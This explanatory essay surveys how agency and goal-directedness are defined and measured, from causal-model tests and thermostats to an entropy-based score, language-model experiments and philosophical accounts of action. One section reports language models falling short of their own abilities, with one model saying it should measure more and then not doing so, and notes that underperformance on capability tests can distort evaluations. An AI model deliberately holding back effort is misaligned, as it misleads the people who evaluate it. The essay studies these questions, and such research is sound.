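| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The second model leaves out the designer, so the thermometer is labelled as a decision. If we measured temperature on a different scale, the designer would have made a different thermometer, so the thermometer seems to respond to what counts as a correct reading. The label is reasonable if it means that someone decided to make this thermometer, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the thermometer decided anything.

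The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. One of the paper's examples is a learning system with two parts, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward they will bring. The actor tries to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict accurately. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, while a simpler model contains one.

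Kenton's group accepts that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the choice of variables. In the comments under the forum post, zac_kenton expected that using fewer, coarser variables would usually not change whether a system contains any agent, though it could change how many. He had no results to support this. Abel and colleagues go further, citing the method to support their view that agency always depends on a frame. They hold that whether a system appears to contain an agent sometimes depends on which plausible set of variables is chosen.

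Kenton and colleagues require a clear procedure for measuring each variable and intervening on it, so two experimenters who agree on the variables and procedures should find the same arrows, even if they disagree about what an agent is. But the method doesn't specify which variables to choose, and a poor choice can hide an agent. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that contained only the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk around his garden.

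### The need for experiments

Someone who watches the mouse go right a thousand times can't tell whether it would go left if the cheese moved, because a mechanical mouse that can only go right would behave the same way. We learn which kind of mouse it is only if something changes the consequences of its actions. That change could happen by chance, but Kenton and colleagues assume that we can run experiments, and leave finding agents from observation alone to future work.

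The experiments may be very hard to carry out. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test for an arrow. zac_kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But for each pair, the basic procedure may also have to try every combination of values for the remaining variables, and each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of combinations. The fifth assumption is even more demanding, because it requires that we can change every mechanism in any way we like. We can't, for example, rerun the evolution of mice in a world where food has different effects.

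Everitt answered that the method's main value is conceptual. He considered it almost irrelevant whether anyone can infer the graphs in practice, because the aim is to clarify how concepts such as influence, incentives and agency are related. This is a fair defence of the definition, since even an experiment that nobody can run may clarify what we mean by an agent. But the method often can't settle a disagreement about whether a real system is an agent, because we would have to imagine the result of the experiment, and people who disagree about the system may imagine different results.

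### Thermostats and their designers

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, and doesn't change the thermostat. When the room is too cold, the thermostat turns the heater on, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on. The thermostat's rule doesn't change when the heater's effect does, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent.

But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed a different thermostat. So the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent under the definition. "Discovering Agents" applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a program's policy to earn more reward. The training process would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, so the system that includes this process is an agent.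 The trained policy by itself generally is not, because it no longer changes.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also requires a system to change its behaviour when the relation between its actions and their outcomes changes. It excludes thermostats, which don't do this, and objects that achieve outcomes entirely by accident. Some advanced robotic grippers meet the requirement, because they adjust their policy when part of the gripper becomes less responsive to control signals.

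Everitt used the creation process to answer Carey's question about reflexes. Humans who had evolved under other conditions would have other reflexes, so he saw a spinal reflex as the result of a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He gave the same answer for the ant. He also suggested a narrower class of "proper agents", whose agency is not just inherited. Humans would belong to it because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, while ants probably would not quite. He called his thoughts on this only half-developed.

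Including the creation process makes the definition much less selective. A clockmaker would have built a different clock if the day were longer, and an engineer who needed the opposite output would have built an inverter instead of a copier. Even the coin and its maker pass together if the maker would have produced a biased coin for a customer who needed one. The rock in the pipe is still excluded if it rolled there, but not if a plumber chose it for its size. The wider test separates things that someone or something shaped for their effects from things that have those effects by accident. It doesn't establish whether the clock alone is an agent.

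Kenton and colleagues nevertheless consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This helps explain where a thermostat's goal comes from. The device stores the set point, but it brings the room to that temperature because its designers chose a rule that suits the heater. The same insight also explains why a thermostat looks purposeful in a normal house but not when we alter the heater.

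Specifying how quickly a system must adapt can reconcile the two verdicts. MacDermott and colleagues compare a person who puts on a coat when it gets cold with a species whose fur becomes warmer over many generations. They use Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, experience, planning, and learning from others. On their account, agency comes in degrees, and a thermostat has less than a fish, which has less than a human. An individual thermostat doesn't adapt its policy during its working life, but a manufacturer's thermostats may adapt from one model to the next.

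Some systems can also keep adapting after training ends. MacDermott's group notes that language models can learn some things from the text a user gives them, so a model might respond to new information about the effects of its actions without further training. As with the learner, whether this counts as a change of policy depends on whether "policy" means the rule the model follows at the moment or the rule that covers everything it might be told.

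## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Discovering Agents* doesn't measure degrees of goal-directedness, so MacDermott and colleagues propose a numerical score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Like Orseau and colleagues, they follow Dennett in asking whether a goal helps to predict behaviour. But they compare predictions based on the goal with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare them with predictions based on a set of devices.

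### The score for a known goal

A mouse that wants cheese may still sometimes go the wrong way, so we can't predict its behaviour from its goal without knowing how competent it is. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence by taking, for each average utility a system could achieve, the most random policy that achieves it. This choice assumes only that the system has the goal and achieves it to that degree.

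For a single decision, these policies have a simple form. If *U*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of decision *d* in situation *s*, the probability of choosing *d* is

*π*_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* *U*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(*β* *U*(*d′*, *s*)),

where the sum runs over all the available decisions *d′*. The number *β* is the rationality parameter. At *β* = 0, all decisions are equally likely. As *β* grows, better decisions become more likely, until only the best remain. A negative *β* favours bad decisions.

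The score of a policy *π* that chooses among *n* decisions is

MEG(*π*) = the maximum, over all *β*, of E[log₂ *π*_β(*d* | *s*) − log₂(1/*n*)],

where E is the average over the situations the system meets and the decisions it makes. The first term measures how well the goal predicts those decisions, and the second how well random guessing would. The score is therefore the number of bits by which the goal beats chance. When there are several decisions, we add up their contributions. The best *β* is the one whose policy earns the same average utility as the system does.

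In the paper's main example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it four times in five. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best *β* is about 0.69, which gives a policy that goes towards the cheese equally often, and the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, with an infinite *β*. The score doesn't depend on the units of utility, because doubling all the utilities just halves the best *β*.

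The score is between zero and log₂ *n* for each decision. A uniformly random policy scores zero. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only best policy for the goal, or the only worst one. Every policy also scores zero if the system's decisions can't affect the utility. All policies then earn the same utility, and the most random of them is uniform guessing, so the goal predicts the decisions no better than chance.

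Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that wandering at random in a grid without cheese is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They concede that the mouse then scores zero, but point out that no behaviour could score higher there. This is not a serious problem, because a score of zero means the goal doesn't help us predict the mouse, however many other behaviours share that score. In another of their examples, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and the score is again zero if both moves have the same utility.

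### The coin and the copier

Suppose the goal is "match the bit", with a utility of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The policy with rationality parameter *β* matches with probability *P* = *e*^β / (*e*^β + 1). If a device matches its input a fraction *m* of the time, this policy beats chance by

1 + *m* log₂ *P* + (1 − *m*) log₂(1 − *P*) bits per step.

For the coin, *m* is 1/2. At *β* = 1, the result is −0.17 bits, which is worse than guessing. The best choice is *β* = 0, so the coin scores zero. For the copier, *m* is 1. The result is 0.55 bits at *β* = 1 and 0.93 at *β* = 3, and as *β* grows it approaches 1 bit, the highest possible score for a choice between two outputs.

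The table compares several devices, in bits per step, for this goal and for the goal of putting out a 1.

| Device | "Match the bit" | "Put out 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 |
| Copier | 1 | 0 |
| Copier that gets one bit in ten wrong | 0.53 | 0 |
| Inverter | 1 | 0 |
| Coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten | 0 | 0.53 |

The inverter scores as high as the copier because always failing is as unlikely to happen by accident as always succeeding. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance, which would give the inverter −1.

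A fair coin scores zero for every goal, as Biehl wanted for noise, but this holds only for noise that makes all outputs equally likely. Like Biehl and Polani's compressibility measure, the score doesn't exclude a biased coin, which scores as high for the goal of outputting 1 as the faulty copier does for the goal of matching its input. To exclude the coin, we would also have to require that a system's outputs depend on its inputs.

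The score also can't distinguish the copier from a learner that has settled on copying, because it covers only the conditions in which we measured them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing those conditions and measuring again, as in *Discovering Agents*, might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit the behavior.

### When the goal is unknown

If we don't know a system's goal, we can calculate the score for every goal in some set and take the highest. We can choose the set by naming some target variables and allowing every utility function over them. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three goals: getting it, avoiding it, and not caring.

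The result depends heavily on the targets. If the only target is the copier's present output, the copier scores zero, because it outputs 0 and 1 equally often. If we add its input to the targets, it scores 1 bit, because the allowed goals then include "match the bit". The clock also scores zero for its present output alone, but 1 bit if we add its previous output, because the goals then include alternating. If the target is the whole sequence of a device's outputs, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, much as every such policy was uniquely optimal for some contrived goal.

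MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing targets that exclude the system's own actions, such as its position in a grid. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. The opposite mistake, leaving out what a system is aiming at, makes its score misleadingly low. They therefore treat a high score as evidence of goal-directedness and a low score as a lack of evidence.

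*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) samples reward functions at random and counts a policy as more coherent if it is optimal for more of them. This avoids having to choose targets, but the results then depend on how we sample the functions.

MacDermott and colleagues showed experimentally that the goal that scores highest for a policy may not be the one the policy was designed for. They used a grid of four rows and ten columns, with the start at the top left, the goal at the top right, and a cliff between them. Wind sometimes pushes the traveller towards the cliff. They enlarged the goal region from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. The table gives the scores in natural-logarithm units, each worth about 1.44 bits.

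| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true goal | Highest score found for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. The highest score hardly changes because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that includes only those squares predicts that policy better. (In the first row, the search missed the true goal, which would have scored higher than anything it found.) With four squares, we know the policy was made for the wider goal, but the method still gives a narrower one a higher score.

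This supports one of Rajcic and Søgaard's stronger objections. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat it now or only to secure it for later. We can tell such goals apart only in situations where they call for different actions, and there are always more distinctions to test.

Means and ends are hard to separate for a similar reason. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions are related to a target only through some intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. A system that aims at something next week must therefore appear at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow. This means we can detect goal-directedness without looking far ahead, but we can't use it to determine what the system wants for its own sake.

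### Do language models use their abilities fully?

A system may do badly at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities for a given goal, and measure it by

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the system's abilities − random result).

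Suppose that random stacking produces towers 15 cm high on average, and that a model could average 18 cm given how well it can measure blocks. If its towers actually average 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3. A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if those abilities are poor.

GD differs from how well a goal predicts a system's behavior. If a copier gets one bit in ten wrong because of a fault it can't correct, its GD is 1 because it does as well as its abilities allow, but its maximum entropy score is only 0.53 bits. The coin can do no better than random, so its GD is zero divided by zero. The measure applies only to systems that can do better than random, so it can't tell us whether a source of noise is an agent.

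Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of them well behind today's. The models worked with three, four or five simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

- build the highest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them;
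- divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal as possible, and state the answer;
- build those two towers, despite random disturbances and irrelevant text;
- do the same without being told the heights.

The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of each task separately, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. For the first task, they recorded the model's errors when it only had to find the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which the model made errors of that size and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is their estimate of what the model could have achieved.

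Most models fell short of this standard, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

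High ability did not guarantee a high goal-directedness score. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers to a given plan, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the plan, so they scored lower. The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

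An alternative explanation is that models do worse in long conversations. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length can't be the full explanation.

The method still depends on the models performing at full ability on the separate parts. If a model underperforms there too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A low score can also come from a competing goal. For example, a model trained to give short answers may stop measuring to keep its answer short. So the test measures commitment to the goal in the instructions, and a model with a low score may be pursuing another goal very well.

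### Judging actions by a model's own map

A system can also do badly because it has a false belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this by looking inside a language model. They treated goal-directedness as arising from beliefs, planning and the choice of actions together.

In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to find the shortest path through grids with walls, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It saw the whole grid as text before each move. In a trial with parts of the grid hidden, even the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. With the whole grid visible, GPT-OSS-20B chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant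 difference, so the model's success didn't depend on a particular layout.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect it had learned from games that keys are worth collecting. Its behaviour therefore fitted the given goal very well but not perfectly, and the errors followed a pattern that a single rationality parameter wouldn't capture.

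To find out what the model "believed", the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was correct about 70 to 75% of the time. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true locations, but it was poor at identifying walls. The researchers treated the probe's output as the model's map and calculated the best moves on it.

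On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The evidence for this is weaker than it may seem. Averaged over the five grid sizes, about 87% of the moves were best on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than the decoded map of its supposed beliefs did. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the real grid, depending on its size. As the researchers suggest, the probe seems to have recovered only a blurred version of what the model knew. Some of the errors that the decoded map appeared to explain may then match it by coincidence, since there are only four possible moves and often more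 than one of them is best.

Another decoder predicted the model's next moves from its internal activity. The decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about the grid and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It got all of the next five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model's internal activity contained some information about a plan, mostly about its first steps.

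But the model may not use the information that a probe can read. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer never changed the next move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in all layers could change the move, but that is close to showing the model a different grid. The researchers therefore leave open whether the map they decoded guides the model's actions.

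Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a system's internals can establish how goal-directed it is, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is a good reason not to expect a goal to look the same in every system. It is a weaker objection to Arghal and colleagues, who studied the activity of a single model, which may well use the same mechanism each time.

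### Three classes of information processing

If a system is capable enough, its behaviour can reveal a lot about its internals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment. The model is more accurate when the agent can achieve longer goals. The theorem gives no useful information about agents that can only achieve one-step goals, so it doesn't help with a copier.

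Recovering a system's goal from its behaviour is harder, because the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, and without further assumptions we can't tell which is right (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive limits on how well we can predict an agent in new environments from its behaviour alone, even if we assume that a world model guides it.

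Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, arguing that outward performance is a poor guide to agency because it depends on circumstances and different mechanisms can produce it. The best poker player may lose through bad luck, and a brain keeps its capacity for agency even if its body can't carry out its intentions. They propose to look instead at how a system transforms its input, *I*, into its output, *R*.

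| Class | Rule, apart from random error | Description |
|---|---|---|
| I | *R* = *αI* | Scales the input, with no memory |
| II | *R* = *T*[*I*] | Transforms the input by a fixed rule, which may use memory |
| III | *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ], *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ) | Transforms the input by a rule that changes with the system's own activity |

In their view, only systems in Class III can be agents, though not all of them are. The condition seems to work well for the test systems. The copier belongs to Class I, and the coin is pure random error. The clock and the switch never change their rules. Only the learner does, as in *Discovering Agents*. (Strictly, the learner's rule depends on its reward, which the equation for *G* leaves out, but the verbal description covers it.)

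The thermostat is harder to classify. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though both switch fully on or off. We should be able to work out a Class I system's input from its output, but we can't tell from "heater on" whether the room is at 12 degrees or 15. The "thermostat" in their simulation doesn't settle which class thermostats belong in either, because an outside signal switches it back and forth regardless of its input.

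Their example of Class III is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received, with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity to its recent activity. They say explicitly that it doesn't learn. A pencil also seems to fit the equations, since each line blunts the tip and so changes the next line. These cases don't refute the proposal, since many things that aren't agents may meet a necessary condition for agency, but they show that a rule can change without the change serving any goal.

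A deeper problem is that we can rewrite any Class III system as a Class II system by counting its current rule, *T*ₜ, as part of its memory. The rule *G* that updates *T*ₜ is fixed, so the whole system then follows a fixed rule with memory. Kagan and colleagues treat the ordinary memristor this way. Its response to a voltage changes over time, but they put it in Class II because fixed equations govern the change. Fixed equations also govern the adjustable version. The learner's class likewise depends on whether its setting counts as its rule or its memory, which is the same difficulty that *Discovering Agents* had in defining its policy.

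The hierarchy relies partly on behaviour. To tell their three devices apart, Kagan and colleagues plotted outputs against inputs, tracked how strongly each device responded over time, and measured the delay between a change in the input and a change in the output. They needed a model of each device's internal workings to build the simulations, but not to make these measurements. Their argument counts against judging a system by how well it performs in one set of circumstances, but not against varying the inputs and watching how the outputs change.

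## Is goal-directedness needed to tell agents from processes?

The argument for requiring goals works by elimination. If an agent only has to act, a coin counts as one, because its surroundings don't determine how it lands. If an agent's earlier state must also determine what it does, the coin is ruled out but a clock still counts. If an agent's outputs must instead depend on its inputs, the clock is ruled out but a wire counts, because it puts out whatever it receives. None of these is an agent, so the definition needs something else, and goals are the obvious candidate.

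Each step is correct, but the argument tries the requirements only one at a time, and we could impose them all together. The coin and the clock would then fail because they perceive nothing, and the wire because it doesn't act. Even the copier that gets one bit in ten wrong would fail, because its errors come from noise and not from its own state. Of the test systems, only the switch clearly passes. The learner passes at first, but once it has settled, a record of past rewards in its surroundings would determine what it does.

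To close the gap, we need a mere process that perceives, acts and determines its own actions. A cracked stone does all three, and a stone is about as clear an example of a mere process as we have. When someone knocks on a stone, it sounds clear if it is solid and dull if it has a crack inside. The cracked stone perceives the knock in Biehl's sense, because the knock makes a difference to what the stone does next. It acts, because a solid stone could have lain in the same place with the same surroundings. And its own earlier state determines which sound it makes.

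We could add another requirement that doesn't mention goals, such as having a memory, but a vending machine that takes two coins would meet it, because it stores the fact that the first has been inserted. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* excludes the vending machine because it never does what it "thinks" will bring it a coin, and that reason does mention a goal.

The argument can't rule out that someone will find a goal-free requirement that works. Goals also help only if we restrict which ones count. Otherwise the stone has the goal of sounding dull when someone knocks on it, just as every deterministic policy is the single best policy for some contrived goal. A better reason to exclude the stone is that it would make the same sound whatever the sound led to. *Discovering Agents* requires that an agent would act differently if its actions had different consequences. We can state this requirement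 without the word "goal", but it is hard to see what it detects other than goals.

### Guidance without intentions

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt asked what distinguishes what an agent does from what merely happens to it. He argued that this contrast exists in spiders as well as people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, a spider walking across a table directly controls its leg movements, which have the aim of taking it from one place to another. If a boy ties strings to the spider's legs and pulls them, the legs may move in the same way, but the spider isn't walking. An account of action therefore can't depend on intentions or other faculties that spiders lack.

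Frankfurt removes intentions from the definition of action but keeps purposes, and he adds the condition that the agent must guide the movement. A person's pupils widen when the light fades. This serves a purpose, but a mechanism in the eye, rather than the person, guides the movement. So on his view a movement can have a goal and still not be an action of the agent. Telling a person from a mechanism inside the person is fairly easy, but the condition is much harder to apply to a thermostat, which consists of little more than the mechanism that switches the heater.

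Guidance doesn't require constant intervention. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill is happy with the car's speed and direction and does nothing, but would brake or steer if the car went off course. The same reasoning applies to the gliding bird, the case that made it hard to define agency by the use of energy.

Another of Frankfurt's examples, from 1969, is a problem for Biehl's definition of action. Someone does something for their own reasons, while a second person stands ready to force them to do it if they are about to decide otherwise. The first person seems to have acted, although their surroundings would have produced the same movement anyway. Di Nucci argues that this example is incompatible with Frankfurt's own account of guidance. If only guided movements are actions, a movement that someone else forces isn't an action, so the first person could have avoided *acting*.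 Biehl's conditions can give the same result, but only if we describe the person's state in enough detail to include what guided the movement.

### Actions with no further purpose

Some actions seem to have no purpose. O'Brien, citing the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse (1991), mentions a person who scratches out the eyes in a photograph of a rival, and another who whistles while working. The first person need not believe the scratching will hurt the rival, and the second isn't whistling to achieve anything. Neither has a purpose in mind, but both are clearly acting.

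These examples refute the idea that every action is a means to something else. They are less of a problem for the idea that agents have goals, because the actions still have targets. If the photograph slips, the person will steady it and keep scratching at the eyes. A whistler who misses a note may go back and correct it. O'Brien therefore counts both actions as purposeful behaviour.

Ginet, O'Connor and Lowe disagree more deeply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, they hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and without an earlier intention. On their view, agency comes from this power to start actions, which reasons can influence but don't constitute. A being could then, in principle, be an agent without ever having a goal.

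Such a being's actions, like uncaused acts of will, would look like noise to an outside observer. Defenders of the view may accept this, because they want to explain what agency is, not how to detect it. But then we can't use their account to tell agents from mere processes. People who only occasionally act for no reason are easier to account for, because they have goals at other times and so still count as agents.

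### Are thermostats agents?

Even if agents need goals, having a target may not be enough to make something an agent. McGregor and colleagues point out that some researchers in artificial intelligence, including Russell and Norvig, count thermostats as agents. The philosophers Hans Jonas (1953) and Fred Dretske (1999) hold that a thermostat at most behaves as if it were an agent.

A thermostat fits the working definition well. It perceives the temperature, and if its set point is hidden from its surroundings, it counts as acting for the same reason the switch does. It also brings the room back to the set point after a disturbance. To exclude it, we need a stricter definition of a goal.

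Jonas distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. A thermostat serves the people in the house but doesn't need warmth itself, whereas an animal that looks for food will die without it. This distinction is close to the requirement that an agent's norms come from the conditions of its own survival. It clearly excludes thermostats, but it would also exclude any robot that doesn't have to keep itself going, however well the robot planned.

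Dretske required learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, summarises his conditions for an output to be an action:

1. the system has an internal state that is correlated with some feature of its surroundings;
2. the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state;
3. it learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when the bird sees a red pellet. Once the bird finds that the pellets taste good, that state comes to trigger pecking. A thermostat has a state correlated with low temperatures, but its makers connected that state to the heater. Dretske also excluded the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer, because evolution made the connection there.

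Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter if evolution or design can produce the same arrangement. Suppose that one bird hatches with a tendency to peck at red pellets and another learns it, and that their brains are now exactly alike. Dretske would call only the second bird's pecking an action. He would presumably also have to deny that a spider acts when it walks on the day it hatches, although Frankfurt treats walking spiders as clear cases of agency. Butlin notes that plants and simple devices would count as agents without the learning requirement, but he calls this reply unsatisfying. It would not convince someone who is unsure whether simple devices such as thermostats are agents.

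Butlin's own complaint is that Dretske asks for too little. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, learned from labelled pictures. After each picture, the training process compared the program's answer with the correct label and adjusted the program to make the correct answer more likely. AlexNet thus came to have internal states that were correlated with pandas and learned to answer "panda" when it was in them. It meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't pursue anything. Butlin compares it to the heart, which can do its job well or badly but is not an agent. (A glacier doesn't even have a job to do badly.)

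He therefore adds that an agent must be able to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. Reinforcement learning can lead to this. In one common method, the system estimates the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s*. After receiving a reward *R* and reaching a new state *s′*, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

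where *a′* is the best action in the new state and *γ* is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that one path gives 1 point at once and another gives nothing but leads to a place where the system can earn 10. With *γ* = 0.9, the estimate for the second path approaches 9, and the system learns to give up the immediate point.

This is a good account of pursuing a goal through means, but it is demanding. The learner among the test systems seems not to qualify, because its inputs are random whatever it does, so no output can improve its later position. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, instead start from a theory of goal-directed systems and explain agency by how control is organised within them.

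The dispute about thermostats is mostly about whose goal the set point is. Unlike the cracked stone, a thermostat corrects disturbances, but people chose both its target and its rule. It also keeps following the rule even when the rule stops working. This inflexibility is a good reason to deny that a thermostat alone is an agent, regardless of how it got the rule.

### Choices that look like noise

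*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* extends the same doubt to living things. It challenges the dominant view in biology that an organism is an agent if it can produce goal-directed behaviour. We can write an animal's behaviour as a function of everything it senses, *B* = *f*(Γ), and then ask what explains *f*. If natural selection shaped the function, then selection fixed in advance what the animal will do, much as engineers fix what a robot lawnmower will do. In that case, the animal behaves in a goal-directed way without being the cause of its behaviour.

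On the deliberation model, agency begins where inherited goals don't settle what to do. The animal weighs several goals and then commits to one course of action. Such choices are specific to the individual and the occasion, so they can look like noise to a biologist who studies what animals of that type generally do. If the model is right, a test that discards everything that looks like noise may discard the best examples of agency.

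The model still requires goals, because the animal must have several to weigh. It rejects only the idea that pursuing one goal is enough. It also needs a way to distinguish a choice from a random disturbance that decides the outcome. Buridan's donkey, which stands halfway between two equally good piles of hay, suggests part of the answer. Chance may decide which pile the donkey goes to, but its goal limits the options to the two piles. The same is true of a lawnmower that picks at random between two equally good directions, so breaking a tie can't by itself make something an agent.

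The paper's other argument from the model, that no set of commands could fully determine an animal's behaviour, is less convincing. It relies on a mathematical proof that decision problems with incomplete information, like those animals face, are undecidable. The proof rules out a general procedure for solving every such problem, but an animal can follow a fixed policy without one. The machine built from Sondik's problem follows an optimal policy using only arithmetic.

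### Does the answer depend on the frame?

Abel and colleagues hold that we can't say whether a system has a goal until we have chosen a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Researchers who try to infer a system's reward from its behaviour face the same problem, because a reward that is always zero fits every behaviour. We can say that a broken thermostat, which always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, wants 20 degrees. We can even say that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a principle such as a preference for simple goals or for ones that help us predict behaviour. Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary.

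Abel and colleagues argue informally, and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof of their claim to future work. Their examples show that we need some principle, but not that all principles are equally good. The rock's supposed goal, like that of Dennett's lectern, gives us no new predictions, which is a reason to prefer a principle that excludes it. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we could choose frames by how well they predict or explain.

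A passenger's speed also depends on whether we measure it from the train or the ground, but once we choose a frame, there is a correct answer. If depending on a frame were a reason to drop goals from the definition, it would be an equally good reason to drop the other parts, which depend on one too.

### The absent-minded driver

A coin is a mere process, but agents may behave randomly too. In a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, a driver heading home at night has two exits ahead that look exactly alike. The first leads to a dangerous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. Beyond the second exit there is only a motel, with a payoff of 1. On reaching an exit, the absent-minded driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

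Since the exits look the same, the driver has to use the same rule at both. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the expected payoff is

(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3.

| Probability of continuing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
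| 1/3 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 1 |

To get home, the driver has to act differently in two situations that seem identical. No fixed rule can do this without a memory, but a random rule sometimes does. With *p* = 2/3, the driver gets home two times in nine.

This is consistent with the proof that a random policy is never the only best one, because the proof doesn't apply to a driver without a memory. It relies on a random policy being a mixture of other policies, with a score equal to the average of theirs. That would be true of a driver who tossed one coin before leaving and followed the result at both exits. Such a driver would always exit or always continue, and could expect at most 1. A driver who tosses a coin at each exit may continue at the first and leave at the second, which earns 4. No fixed policy lets a driver without a memory do this, since it requires knowing which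 exit is which. So this driver's random policy is not a mixture of the fixed policies available.

McGregor and colleagues use a version in which only the second exit counts as success. The chance of success is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest only when *p* = 1/2. Their theorem that only deterministic policies are uniquely optimal therefore holds when every deterministic policy is available, but not when we compare only policies without memory.

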